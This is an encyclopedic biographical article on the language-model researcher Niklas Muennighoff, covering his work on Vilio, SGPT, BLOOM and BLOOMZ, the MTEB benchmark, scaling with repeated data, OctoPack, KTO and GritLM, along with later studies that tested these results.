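# Niklas Muennighoff: education, research career and main works

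## From Peking University to Hugging Face and the BigScience project (2020 to 2022)

Niklas Muennighoff is a Munich-born researcher on large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and can then answer questions or write. Other researchers know Muennighoff mainly for MTEB, a benchmark for comparing search and similarity models, for studies of how to train language models on limited data, and for several open models, whose weights anyone can download. Much of this work came out of large collaborations, first around the company Hugging Face, then at Contextual AI and the Allen Institute for AI. Muennighoff is now a PhD student in computer science at Stanford, and in 2026 was also credited as a co-author of Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor.

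### Education and the hateful-memes contest

Muennighoff's first degree was a bachelor's in business administration from Peking University, finished at the top of the class, according to the biography *Niklas Muennighoff* by Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a graduate scholarship programme at Stanford. Muennighoff's first notable AI work, from the same years, was an entry in a public contest on detecting hateful memes, run in 2020 by Facebook AI (the company is now Meta). It came second. Knight-Hennessy Scholars reports that 3,300 teams took part, while Muennighoff's own paper gives the figure as 3,300 participants.

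The organisers designed the contest to be hard. A meme lays a line of text over a picture, and often neither is offensive alone. The organisers supplied 8,500 memes for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for the test. They included near-copies in which changing only the text or only the picture makes a hateful meme harmless, so a program that analyses just one of the two fails.

*Vilio* (Muennighoff, 2020) describes an entry built from five existing image-and-text models. An object detector picked out 36 to 100 regions in each picture, and descriptions of those regions went into the models with the meme's text. All five models had already been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on general material. Muennighoff then fine-tuned them, which means training them further, on a smaller, chosen set of memes. Muennighoff trained three to five copies of each model, 19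 in all, with different random starts and image features. The final score for a meme combined the copies' averaged predictions, with some of the weights fitted on the development memes.

The contest measured, in effect, the chance that a system would score a randomly picked hateful meme higher than a randomly picked harmless one. Vilio reached 82.5%, against 71.4% for the best of the organisers' baseline models and 82.7% for the people they had tested. It nearly matched those people at ranking memes but did worse when asked for a plain yes or no, getting 75.4% of the memes right against their 84.7%. The organisers noted that their human testers were not experts. The best single model in the ensemble already scored 80.6%, so the other models together added about two points. A gain of that size can improve a contest placing, but it doesn't justify the extra computation for a platform that has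 to screen memes cheaply. Muennighoff left getting the same result with less computation to future work.

### SGPT: a text generator as a search tool

Muennighoff was again the sole author of his next paper, with Peking University as his affiliation, but its subject was search rather than memes. Modern search systems rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, computed so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The system embeds every document once, embeds the query when it arrives, and returns the nearest documents.

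In early 2022 most good embeddings came from fairly small BERT-type models, which process a text in both directions at once. The largest models were GPT-type models, built to generate text, and they gave poor embeddings because they process text in only one direction. A language model splits text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers for each. A GPT-type model computes each list from the token itself and the tokens before it. The first token's list therefore contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, and only the last token's list covers the whole text. Averaging the lists gives the early tokens as much weight as the late ones, even though their lists reflect less of the text. Using only the last token's list discards all the others.

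In *SGPT*, Muennighoff (2022) proposed a weighted average that gives later tokens more weight. In a text of S tokens, token number i gets the weight i / (1 + 2 + … + S), so with four tokens the weights are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. In the tests, this method beat both alternatives, and its lead over the plain average grew when the model went from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

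Even with weighting, GPT-type models without further training stayed far behind BERT, so Muennighoff fine-tuned them on matched pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The training moved the two embeddings in each pair closer together and the question's embedding away from those of the other passages in the batch. He updated only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer. In the largest model, these were about 700,000 of 5.8 billion parameters, or 0.012%. Someone already running the underlying 22.5-gigabyte model needed 22 extra megabytes to turn it into a search tool.

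Muennighoff tested SGPT on BEIR, a collection of 19 search datasets. Scores range from 0 to 1 according to how high a system ranks the relevant documents. The 5.8-billion-parameter SGPT averaged 0.490, compared with 0.458 for GTR-XXL, the best earlier embedding model, and 0.428 for BM25, a classic keyword method. On the 11 datasets for which OpenAI had reported results for its 175-billion-parameter embedding model, SGPT scored 0.550 and OpenAI's model 0.528.

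These leads depend heavily on one dataset. On a collection of Covid-19 questions, SGPT scored 0.873, against 0.501 for GTR-XXL and 0.649 for OpenAI's model. Muennighoff suggested this might be because the underlying model's pretraining text ran to mid-2020 and so included material on the pandemic. Without that dataset, by the paper's own figures, SGPT averages 0.468 against 0.456 for GTR-XXL, and 0.518 against 0.516 in the comparison with OpenAI's model. Nearly tying with a model thirty times the size is still a good result, but the averages that include the Covid-19 dataset make it look like a clear win. SGPT also needed more storage and computation. Each embedding held 4,096 numbers where GTR-XXL used 768, so an index took about five times the storage, and embedding one collection of 15 million documents took six days on a high-end graphics processor.

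The paper also describes a second method, which needs no fine-tuning. It puts each document into a prompt, measures the probability the model assigns to the user's query as the continuation, and sorts the documents by that probability. Reordering the top 100 results of the keyword search in this way raised the BEIR average from 0.428 to 0.462. The method is slow because the model must process every candidate document again for each query.

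### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience was an attempt to build a very large language model in the open. At the time, such models came almost entirely from rich companies, which often kept them private and trained them mostly on English. The project started when the French agency GENCI granted it time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Its founding members were Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and French researchers in language technology. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, was the project's initiator and senior chair, according to his speaker biography at MIT Technology Review. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered and were divided among 30 working groups, and hundreds of them contributed directly to the project's releases.

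BigScience's main product was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. The project trained it on 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022). The organisers started with a list of widely spoken languages, and any group of three or more fluent participants could add another if they took on selecting its sources. Volunteers picked many of the sources by hand, but 38% of the text came from a general web crawl. English made up about 30% of the corpus, while some languages had very little text, such as Bambara with less than half a megabyte. Anyone could download the model, under a licence that restricts some uses.

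Muennighoff had a substantial role in BLOOM, but was one of many contributors and led neither BLOOM nor BigScience. The BLOOM paper names Muennighoff among 35 "major contributors" and lists Muennighoff in five working groups: prompt engineering, architecture, engineering, evaluation and broader impacts. Muennighoff was the sole author of SGPT and Vilio, and the lead author of the two larger papers from the Hugging Face period, on BLOOMZ and MTEB. In this field, the lead author is named first and has usually done most of the work.

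Neither the BLOOM paper nor Muennighoff's Hugging Face profile gives the date when Muennighoff joined BigScience or started work at the company. SGPT appeared in February 2022, and a revised version with measurements from June still lists only Peking University as Muennighoff's affiliation. The MTEB paper of October and the BLOOMZ paper of November list Hugging Face, which suggests a move around the middle of 2022, though affiliations on papers can lag behind job changes. The volunteer work probably began earlier, since the architecture group had to finish before BLOOM's training could start. Muennighoff was also already active in open-source AI, having co-authored the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a 2021 testing tool that BigScience used to choose BLOOM's design.

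### BLOOMZ and mT0: instructions in many languages

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. BigScience had earlier addressed this in English with T0. It collected many existing datasets, rewrote each example as an instruction with its answer, and fine-tuned the model on the whole mixture, which made the model better at kinds of tasks that were not in the mixture. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked whether this also works across languages.

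The team built xP3, a collection of tasks in the same 46 languages as BLOOM, with 39% of the data in English. The instructions were in English even when the material was in Chinese or Swahili. In a variant, xP3mt, many of the instructions were machine-translated into the language of the material. The team fine-tuned BLOOM on xP3 to produce BLOOMZ, and did the same with mT5, an older multilingual model from Google, to produce mT0. They excluded three kinds of task from fine-tuning and used them for testing: working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right continuation of a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

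Before fine-tuning, BLOOM did little better than guessing on these tasks when given an instruction but no worked examples. Fine-tuning on English data alone improved its results in other languages, by more than half on the continuation task, and the multilingual mixture improved them further. Scores also rose in languages that neither training stage had deliberately included. In the clearest case, Thai, accuracy rose even though the team estimated that the language made up only about 20 million of the roughly 350 billion tokens in BLOOM's pretraining text. The team checked whether superficial differences between the test sentences could give the answers away, and judged these too small to explain the gain. They conjecture that the model learns skills that are partly independent of any one language.

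Training BLOOMZ on translated instructions helped less than one might expect. On the sentence-inference test, it raised accuracy on instructions written by human translators from roughly 41% to 45%, but lowered accuracy on English instructions from roughly 53% to 49%. The model therefore still did better with English instructions, a drawback for a model meant to serve speakers of other languages.

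Two other results were less favorable to BLOOM and the recipe. First, the largest mT0, with 13 billion parameters, beat BLOOMZ, with 176 billion. The team attributed this to a different architecture and to longer pretraining, on 1 trillion tokens compared with BLOOM's 366 billion. BLOOM was very large for the amount of text it had learned from, and Muennighoff's best-known study, the following year, was about how to spend a training budget when text is limited. Second, most answers in xP3 are a sentence or less, and BLOOMZ learned to give short answers. On a test of writing small programs, its solutions had 70% fewer characters than BLOOM's, and it got 12.1% right at the first try, compared with 15.5% for BLOOM. A crude fix, preventing the model from stopping before a set length, raised its score on one translation test by nine points.

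### MTEB, the benchmark for embeddings

When SGPT appeared, it was hard to tell which embedding model was best. Developers tested their models on a few datasets, often for a single use such as judging how similar two sentences are, so it was unclear whether the same model would work for search or for grouping documents. In *MTEB*, Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) combined the common tests into one piece of software, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, with a public leaderboard. It covered eight types of task, 58 datasets and 112 languages, although only ten of the datasets were multilingual. The team tested 33 models on it in nearly 5,000 experiments.

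| Task type | What the embeddings must do | Strongest model in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Bitext mining | Match sentences with their translations | LaBSE |
| Classification | Serve as input to a simple classifier | ST5-XXL |
| Clustering | Group texts by topic | ST5-XXL, with the far smaller MPNet level |
| Pair classification | Tell whether two texts are duplicates or paraphrases | GTR-XL |
| Reranking | Put a short list of texts in order of relevance | MPNet |
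| Retrieval | Find relevant documents in a large collection | SGPT, 5.8 billion parameters |
| Semantic similarity | Score how close two sentences are in meaning | ST5-XXL |
| Summarization | Score machine summaries against human ones | Multilingual MPNet |

No method was best at every task, so the right model depended on the job. Rankings differed sharply between retrieval and similarity. ST5-XXL had the best English average, 59.5, and beat Muennighoff's own SGPT on similarity, but it scored only 42.2 on retrieval, where SGPT reached 50.3. Larger models tended to do better but were slower, and the team recommended the small MPNet and MiniLM models to anyone who needed a compromise between speed and performance.

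One weakness of the benchmark from the start was that some models had trained on data that was also in the test. MPNet and MiniLM, for example, had probably seen part of one of the reranking datasets. Muennighoff and colleagues chose to ignore such overlap, arguing that it would have little effect on an average over enough datasets. That was reasonable for models built before the benchmark existed. It is much less reasonable once a public leaderboard helps developers promote their models, because they can then train on the benchmark's datasets, or very similar ones, and rank higher without their models getting any better at new material.

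The benchmark's successor, *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), expanded it to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, or more than 1,000 languages if translation matching is included. Kenneth Enevoldsen of Aarhus University was lead author, and Muennighoff, listed last of 86 authors, was on the managing team. Contributors, many of them volunteers without institutional backing, earned points towards authorship by submitting and reviewing datasets. The managers call this system imperfect because a ready-made dataset earned as many points as one that took weeks to clean. A new English version cut the original 56 tasks to 41 and left out two popular datasets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, because so many models train on them.

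Three small English models then fell in the rankings, and Enevoldsen and colleagues think this is probably because the models had been trained on those two datasets, which would have inflated their earlier scores. The rest of the order mostly held, with a correlation of 0.90 between rankings on the old and new versions, so the old leaderboard still had value, at least for the dozen or so models compared. The new version also takes much less time to run. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about three hours on one current graphics processor, while the old version could take two days on an earlier one.

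In the multilingual results, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a model with 560 million parameters, had the highest average score, 63.2. It beat two models with 7 billion parameters, including Muennighoff's later GritLM, which scored 60.9. This would surprise anyone who had read the 2022 paper as an argument for larger models. The smaller model was built on one trained on text in 100 languages, while the two larger ones were built on a model trained mostly on English. The gap in scores was widest for languages with few speakers.

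By then MTEB had become the standard. Its leaderboard supported over 300 models by early 2025, and Knight-Hennessy Scholars report that the software was downloaded more than a million times in 2024 and name OpenAI and Google among its users. In July 2026 *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) still described it as the de facto reference leaderboard. The dblp publication list *Niklas Muennighoff* includes extensions of the benchmark to Scandinavian languages, to images and to measuring how well humans do on the same tasks. Muennighoff co-authored all three, but other researchers were the lead authors.

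Current papers treat the first English version as out of date. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) reports results on the second version, which it describes as a more realistic test of how a model performs on new data. It also reports results on RTEB, a newer retrieval benchmark for fields such as law, finance and health care. RTEB's organisers keep part of the test data private so that developers cannot train on it. Outsiders can run only the open part, which is 16 datasets in that paper, and have to trust the organisers for the rest.

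## Repeated training data, code models and the NeurIPS award (2023)

More text would have helped BLOOM, but text was getting scarce. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found in 2022 that the best use of a training budget is to increase model size and training text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models therefore need more text, but the supply grows slowly. Muennighoff explained the problem in a conference talk in December 2023, included in Latent Space's podcast *NeurIPS 2023 Recap* (2023) from about the 52nd minute. By one estimate at the time, high-quality text such as books and papers would run out in 2024. Such text was already scarce in languages with few speakers. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later projection that all public human-written text will run out in 2028.

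When new text runs short, developers can train on the same text again. Most machine learning uses many full passes over the training data, called epochs, but developers of language models mostly did not. OpenAI's GPT-3 team sampled its data without replacement, Google's PaLM team deliberately avoided repetition, and a 2019 paper was titled *One Epoch Is All You Need*. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much the extra passes help.

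### The training runs

The study used about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters trained on up to 900 billion tokens. Muennighoff led the project and implemented, trained and evaluated all the models. Most of the eight co-authors worked at Hugging Face, among them Thomas Wolf and Colin Raffel. Boaz Barak was at Harvard and Sampo Pyysalo at the University of Turku. Alexander Rush, later a colleague of Muennighoff's at Cursor, was at Cornell and Hugging Face.

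Few academic groups could have paid for these runs, which took about 3 million GPU hours on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland that was then the largest in Europe. At the peak, the team used 2,200 of LUMI's nodes at once, or 86% of its graphics processors. In LUMI's *The NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards honor researchers* (2023), Muennighoff calls this a world record for AI research on AMD hardware.

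In the first experiment, the team kept the computation fixed and reduced the amount of unique text. Every run trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 55 billion tokens in total. One run used 55 billion unique tokens, another went through 14 billion tokens four times, and the most extreme went through 1.25 billion tokens 44 times. The team measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text, on text outside the training set. Loss on the training text would have been misleading because it keeps falling as a model memorises that text.

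Up to four epochs, the loss was almost the same as with fresh text. After that it got steadily worse. Ordinary language tests gave much the same picture. Three of them are HellaSwag, which involves picking the most likely continuation of a short description, ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, and SciQ, which pairs science questions with a supporting passage. A score of zero is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect. Each figure is an average over five models with different random starts.

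| Epochs | Different tokens | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 billion | 24.7 | 44.5 | 83.2 |
| 4 | 14 billion | 24.3 | 44.3 | 81.9 |
| 7 | 9 billion | 24.1 | 44.2 | 81.6 |
| 14 | 4 billion | 22.8 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| 44 | 1.25 billion | 16.7 | 28.9 | 59.3 |

The team used 19 such tests, but on several of them, models of this size barely beat guessing at any number of epochs, so those tests could not have shown much damage. The loss measurements are the stronger evidence, and they showed the same trend on a second, noisier collection of web text.

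### The formula for effective data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and amount of training data. The Chinchilla law adds a fixed minimum, a term that shrinks as parameters increase, and a term that shrinks as training tokens increase. It treats every token as new. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the token count with "effective data", the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text.

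They assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is δ and the unique text is U, the passes are worth U, then (1 − δ)U, then (1 − δ)²U, and so on. Adding them up and simplifying the sum gives

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − exp(−R/R*))

Here D′ is the effective data, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant equal to (1 − δ)/δ. Fitting R* to 182 of the runs gave a value of 15.4, so each repetition is worth roughly 6% less than the previous one.

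Four epochs mean three repetitions, so R = 3. Four passes over the same text are then worth 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)), or about 3.7, times the unique data, compared with 4 times for the same amount of fresh text. The difference has little effect on the results because the law raises the data to a power of only 0.35, so a 7% shortfall in effective data increases the data term of the loss by about 2.5%.

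With more epochs, the shortfall grows quickly. Ten epochs are equivalent to 7.8 times the unique data. The 44-epoch run processed 55 billion tokens, but these were equivalent to only about 19 billion unique tokens, or 15.4 times the 1.25 billion it had. In the formula, the exponential goes to zero as R increases, so D′ approaches but never exceeds U · (1 + R*), which is 16.4 times the unique data.

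The team treated model size in the same way. Parameters beyond the number the Chinchilla scaling law prescribes for the unique text also lose value, and do so faster than repeated text, with a constant of 5.3. Someone with spare computation but no more text should therefore use more of it for extra epochs than for a larger model. In the talk, Muennighoff described a direct test with 25 billion unique tokens. A model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, had a lower loss and better test scores than a larger model that followed Chinchilla's proportions and used the same amount of computation.

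The paper also applies the law to Galactica, a science model from Meta with 120 billion parameters and one of the few earlier models trained for several epochs. Its developers trained it for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens and stopped when the loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch. Muennighoff's team had seen similar rises in its own runs, and they were temporary. According to the law, Galactica should have been a third of its size and trained for 12.75 epochs. But the team fitted the law on general web text, and Galactica was trained mostly on scientific text, so these exact figures are doubtful even if a smaller model and more epochs would have been better.

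The R* value of 15.4 depends on what else is in the formula and is not a fixed property of text. When the team let only data lose value and left parameters alone, R* dropped to 2.9, and the formula still explained 74% of the variation among the fitted runs. The full formula explains about 78%, against 14% for Chinchilla without any adjustment, so accounting for repetition clearly matters.

### Code and filters

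Besides repeating data, the team tried two other remedies, one of which was to fill the gap with computer code, which is plentiful. With a budget of 84 billion tokens, up to half could be Python code without any drop in performance on the 19 language tests. Scores on two of the tests improved as soon as the team added code. One test involves turning structured facts into sentences, and the other involves tracking where people in a short story have gone. The team suggests that models learn from code to keep track of changing states over a long stretch of text, which is plausible, though the experiment did not isolate this effect.

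The paper's most optimistic estimate combines the two remedies. Adding enough code to double the dataset and then training on all of it four times gives eight times as many training tokens, which the team expected to be about as good as eight times as much unique data. By the paper's own formula, four passes over the same data are worth slightly less than four times as much unique data.

The third remedy was to loosen the filters that developers use to clean web text, since these discard a lot of it. The team tested two filters. The first kept the quarter of the documents that were most predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia. Training on those 44 billion tokens for about two epochs gave better results than training on the unfiltered text once. The second removed documents with overlapping passages, which left 21 billion tokens and did not improve results. Developers who are short of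 text can apparently skip the second filter without lowering test scores. The team noted that removing duplicates may still reduce how much a model memorises, which the tests did not measure.

### The NeurIPS award

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received about 13,300 submissions in 2023 and accepted 3,540. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) lists two Outstanding Main Track Papers and two Outstanding Main Track Runner-Ups. Muennighoff's paper was one of the runners-up. The other was the paper on Direct Preference Optimization, a method for fitting language models to human preferences. LUMI calls the repeated-data study one of the winners, which slightly overstates the award.

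In the talk, Muennighoff said that about four epochs is a good compromise for many set-ups, that half the data can be code, and that filtering for quality and then repeating the filtered data often beats using the original dataset. As an example of a team that had to go beyond four epochs, he gave the developers of FinGPT, a model for Finnish. They had only 38 billion unique tokens and repeated them for eight epochs to train a 13-billion-parameter model. By the formula, this is worth about as much as one epoch on 6.6 times as many unique tokens. The Latent Space host found the result surprising and praised the team for releasing its models, data and well-documented code.

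### Later tests of the result

A known flaw in the formula is that effective data can level off but never fall. Too many epochs can make a model worse through overfitting, in which it memorises its training text at the expense of general patterns. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs and left most of the affected runs out of the fit. They argued that it hardly matters in practice, since anyone can stop training when the loss stops improving. They also suspected that better regularization, meaning training settings that discourage memorising, would prevent it.

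Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this at Stanford with 200 million tokens of web text. Under the usual settings, too many epochs raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team then increased weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. The usual value is 0.1, which the 2023 study also used. The best values in these tests were between 0.8 and 3.2, and with them each larger model did better than the last.

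That supports the 2023 guess about regularization, but it weakens the advice to prefer epochs to parameters. Extra parameters had looked nearly worthless partly because the training settings let large models overfit. The two studies don't contradict each other outright, since Kim and colleagues assumed unlimited computation, while the 2023 advice was about how to divide a fixed amount of it between epochs and parameters. Even with the stronger settings, the best number of epochs was only 8 or 16, depending on model size.

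The best number of epochs also depends on other settings. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) studied batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update of its parameters. Large batches are standard because they make good use of many processors. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, a batch of 512 sequences gave its best result after 8 epochs, with a loss of 3.12. A batch of 64 gave its best result after 20 epochs, with a loss of 2.98. Cutting the documents into new sequences for each epoch and making two changes to how the model stores its vocabulary moved the best point to 32 epochs. For a model a tenth of the size, the best point moved from 40 epochs to 112 with a smaller batch, and then to 240 with the other changes.

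These numbers are compatible with the four-epoch rule, because Min measured when additional passes stop helping at all, while the rule is about how long they are nearly as good as new text. A 32nd epoch may still lower the loss but help far less than fresh data would. Training with small batches is also slow. By Min's extrapolation, a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years to get near its best stopping point.

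Diffusion language models posed a more direct challenge. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next token, while the diffusion models in these studies learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, which differ on each pass over the same text. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each type and fitted Muennighoff's formula to both. For ordinary models, they again found that about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text. For diffusion models, this held for up to 100 epochs, and R* was around 500. With 100 million unique tokens, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 epochs, compared with 3.71 after 50 epochs for the best ordinary model.

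For the ordinary models, R* was about 31, twice the 2023 value, which is another sign that the constant does not carry over from one set of experiments to the next.

Researchers then disagreed about whether diffusion was the cause. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, reported that adding noise to the training of ordinary models helps but cannot close the gap with diffusion models. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests. The ordinary model scored 46.8 and the diffusion model 48.1. An ordinary model with more weight decay scored 50.0, and one with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, scored 51.3.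 The benefit of dropout depended on where it was applied. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried it only in the attention layers, where a model relates tokens to one another, and saw no benefit. Gao and colleagues got their gain by applying it in the other main type of layer.

The comparison by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, makes it likely that much of diffusion's lead came from weak settings for the ordinary models. With the usual weight decay and 100 million unique tokens, they reproduced the lead, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for an ordinary model of the same size. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model. The loss measured for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true value, so the second result is best read as a tie. Prabhudesai and colleagues had taken the settings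 for their earlier comparison from the 2023 study. They thought this might slightly favour ordinary models, but the weight decay of 0.1 seems to have favoured diffusion.

Xu and colleagues also tested the formula by fitting it to results for smaller amounts of text and using it to predict the loss with 400 million unique tokens. Its typical error was 0.033, about the same as that of the unadjusted Chinchilla law, while their own new formula had an error of 0.006. Xu's team had tuned the settings separately for each model, which Muennighoff's team had not done, so the test fell outside the conditions for which the 2023 formula was made. However, developers with little text and much computation now face the conditions that Xu's team tested.

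Later work confirms the four-epoch rule for ordinary models, and better regularization tends to make repetition more useful. The finding of diminishing returns has also held up. The value of R*, the ceiling of about 16 times the unique data, and the strong preference for epochs over parameters all depended on the training recipe, so they need checking before anyone plans a training run around them. The newer tests by Xu and colleagues stop at 400 million unique tokens and those by Min at 3 billion, with no model much above 1.5 billion parameters, so the 2023 runs are still the better guide to how a few repetitions affect larger models.

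### BigCode: StarCoder and OctoPack

Muennighoff's other main work of 2023 was on models that write programs. It was part of BigCode, an open collaboration that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow set up following the example of BigScience. Its best-known product was StarCoder, an open code model with about 16 billion parameters. Raymond Li was lead author of the StarCoder paper, and Muennighoff was fourth of more than 60 authors.

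Muennighoff was lead author of *OctoPack* (2023), which applied the instruction training of BLOOMZ to code. A common shortcut was to have one of OpenAI's models write the training examples, but OpenAI's terms restrict using such material to build competing models. The OctoPack team instead drew its examples from Git, the system in which most programmers record their work. Each recorded change, or commit, comes with a short message, such as a note that it fixes a certain error. The message can serve as the instruction, the code before the change as the input, and the code after it as the correct answer.

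The team collected CommitPack, 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages. Most commit messages are too vague to teach a model anything, so for fine-tuning the team kept only about 2 gigabytes of commits whose messages read like instructions. It trained StarCoder on these and on conversations written by volunteers to make OctoCoder. On HumanEval, a test of writing small Python functions, OctoCoder solved 46.2% of the problems on the first try, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder and 86.6% for GPT-4. OctoCoder's score was the best among models not trained on OpenAI's output.

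Programmers repair and explain code as well as write new functions, so the team extended HumanEval to cover repair and explanation, in six programming languages. OctoCoder and a related model, OctoGeeX, did best on this wider test among models whose licences allow free use. Commits are mostly small corrections to existing programs, so they are particularly suitable for teaching models to repair code.

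## Work with Contextual AI and the Allen Institute for AI (2023 to 2025)

After Hugging Face, Muennighoff worked with two organisations whose projects overlapped. The company Contextual AI builds AI systems that answer questions from a customer's own documents. Douwe Kiela, who led the company, co-authored the three main papers of this period. The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a nonprofit in Seattle that publishes language models together with their training data and code.

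Muennighoff's February 2024 papers list Contextual AI as his affiliation, so he had joined by then, probably some months earlier. A September 2024 paper lists both Contextual AI and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). His Hugging Face profile showed him as a member of Ai2's group in April 2025 but not in June 2026. This is weak evidence for when the work ended, since such memberships can outlast a job.

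### KTO: training on single ratings

Developers usually finish a language model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. The leading methods in early 2024 needed pairs of answers to the same question, with a note of which was better. Such pairs are scarce and expensive, while a company with a working product can easily collect ratings of single answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. Kawin Ethayarajh, then at Stanford, led the project as an intern at Contextual AI, and Muennighoff was third of the five authors.

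KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. People measure gains and losses from a reference point, feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and care less about each extra dollar the further they are from that point. For example, a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 has an average value of $60, but most people would accept far less than $60 to give it up.

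In KTO, the gain or loss is a change in how likely the model is to give an answer. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to question x, and P₀(y|x) the same probability for a frozen copy from before this stage. The change is

r = log( P(y|x) / P₀(y|x) )

and is positive if training has made the answer more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the pairwise method whose paper was the other NeurIPS runner-up in 2023, compares the changes for the two answers in a pair. Its loss is

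−log σ( β · (r_better − r_worse) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how sharply the loss reacts. KTO has no second answer, so it compares r with a reference point z, the average change over the answers that the model itself would give. The loss for one answer is

good answer: λ_good · ( 1 − σ( β · (r − z) ) )

bad answer: λ_bad · ( 1 − σ( β · (z − r) ) )

Training lowers this loss by making good answers more likely relative to z, and bad answers less likely. The two λ weights let developers compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Computing z exactly would be slow, so the team estimated it by pairing questions with answers to other questions in the same batch.

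With β at its usual value of 0.1, both weights at 1 and z at 0, an answer marked good starts with a loss of 0.5. The loss falls to 0.27 when r reaches 10 and below 0.01 when r reaches 50, so raising r further barely lowers it. The curve is equally flat when r is very negative, so an answer marked good has little effect if training has made it extremely unlikely. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it can also keep the model from learning difficult examples that it needs.

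For the main comparison with DPO, the team split every pair of answers into one good and one bad example, so both methods learned from the same answers. They trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The two methods performed about equally when the models had first been through ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Without that step, KTO did better on the Llama models, while models trained with DPO tended to ramble. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 on school maths problems with KTO and 40.0 with DPO.

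KTO also worked well with much of the training data removed. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart after the team discarded 90% of the good examples. On another dataset, they kept one answer per question, which removed 72% of the data. KTO's answers then won 63.1% of comparisons with a reference answer, against 60.0% for DPO trained on the full data. Each figure has a margin of error above three points, so the result is better read as a tie.

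KTO uses only part of prospect theory. In the original experiments, the median person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain. KTO's default weights are equal, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the total weight of good examples should usually be 1 to 1.5 times that of bad ones. The reference point and the curve seem to help. Removing the reference point lowered the maths score from 53.5 to 49.5, and replacing the curve with a straight line cut the score on a set of reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1.

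*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on another model, and KTO's large advantage in maths did not recur. KTO and DPO each scored 45.5 on the same maths test and averaged 57.7 over seven tests. The team used DPO for the final version because it did better on open-ended questions. The stronger reason to choose KTO is that it can use ratings that DPO cannot.

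*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) later added people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, a part of prospect theory that KTO had left out. It did this by regularly updating the frozen copy and capping the change in each token's probability. With suitable ready-made answers, this performed as well as methods that keep generating new answers during training and ran up to six times faster, but the starting model must already give those answers a fairly high probability.

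### GritLM: one model for search and writing

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system answers from documents, usually needs two models. An embedding model finds the relevant passages, and a language model reads them and writes the answer. Muennighoff's SGPT had turned a text generator into a search tool, but the resulting model could no longer write useful text. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024) trained a single model, GritLM, to do both jobs.

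The prompt's format determines the model's mode. In embedding mode, each token can draw on every other token, including later ones, so a plain average over the text works without SGPT's weighting. In writing mode, each token draws only on the tokens before it. In a trial with both tasks, letting the embedding mode use tokens in both directions raised the average MTEB score from 62.8 with SGPT's method to 64.0.

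Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = a · L_embed + b · L_write

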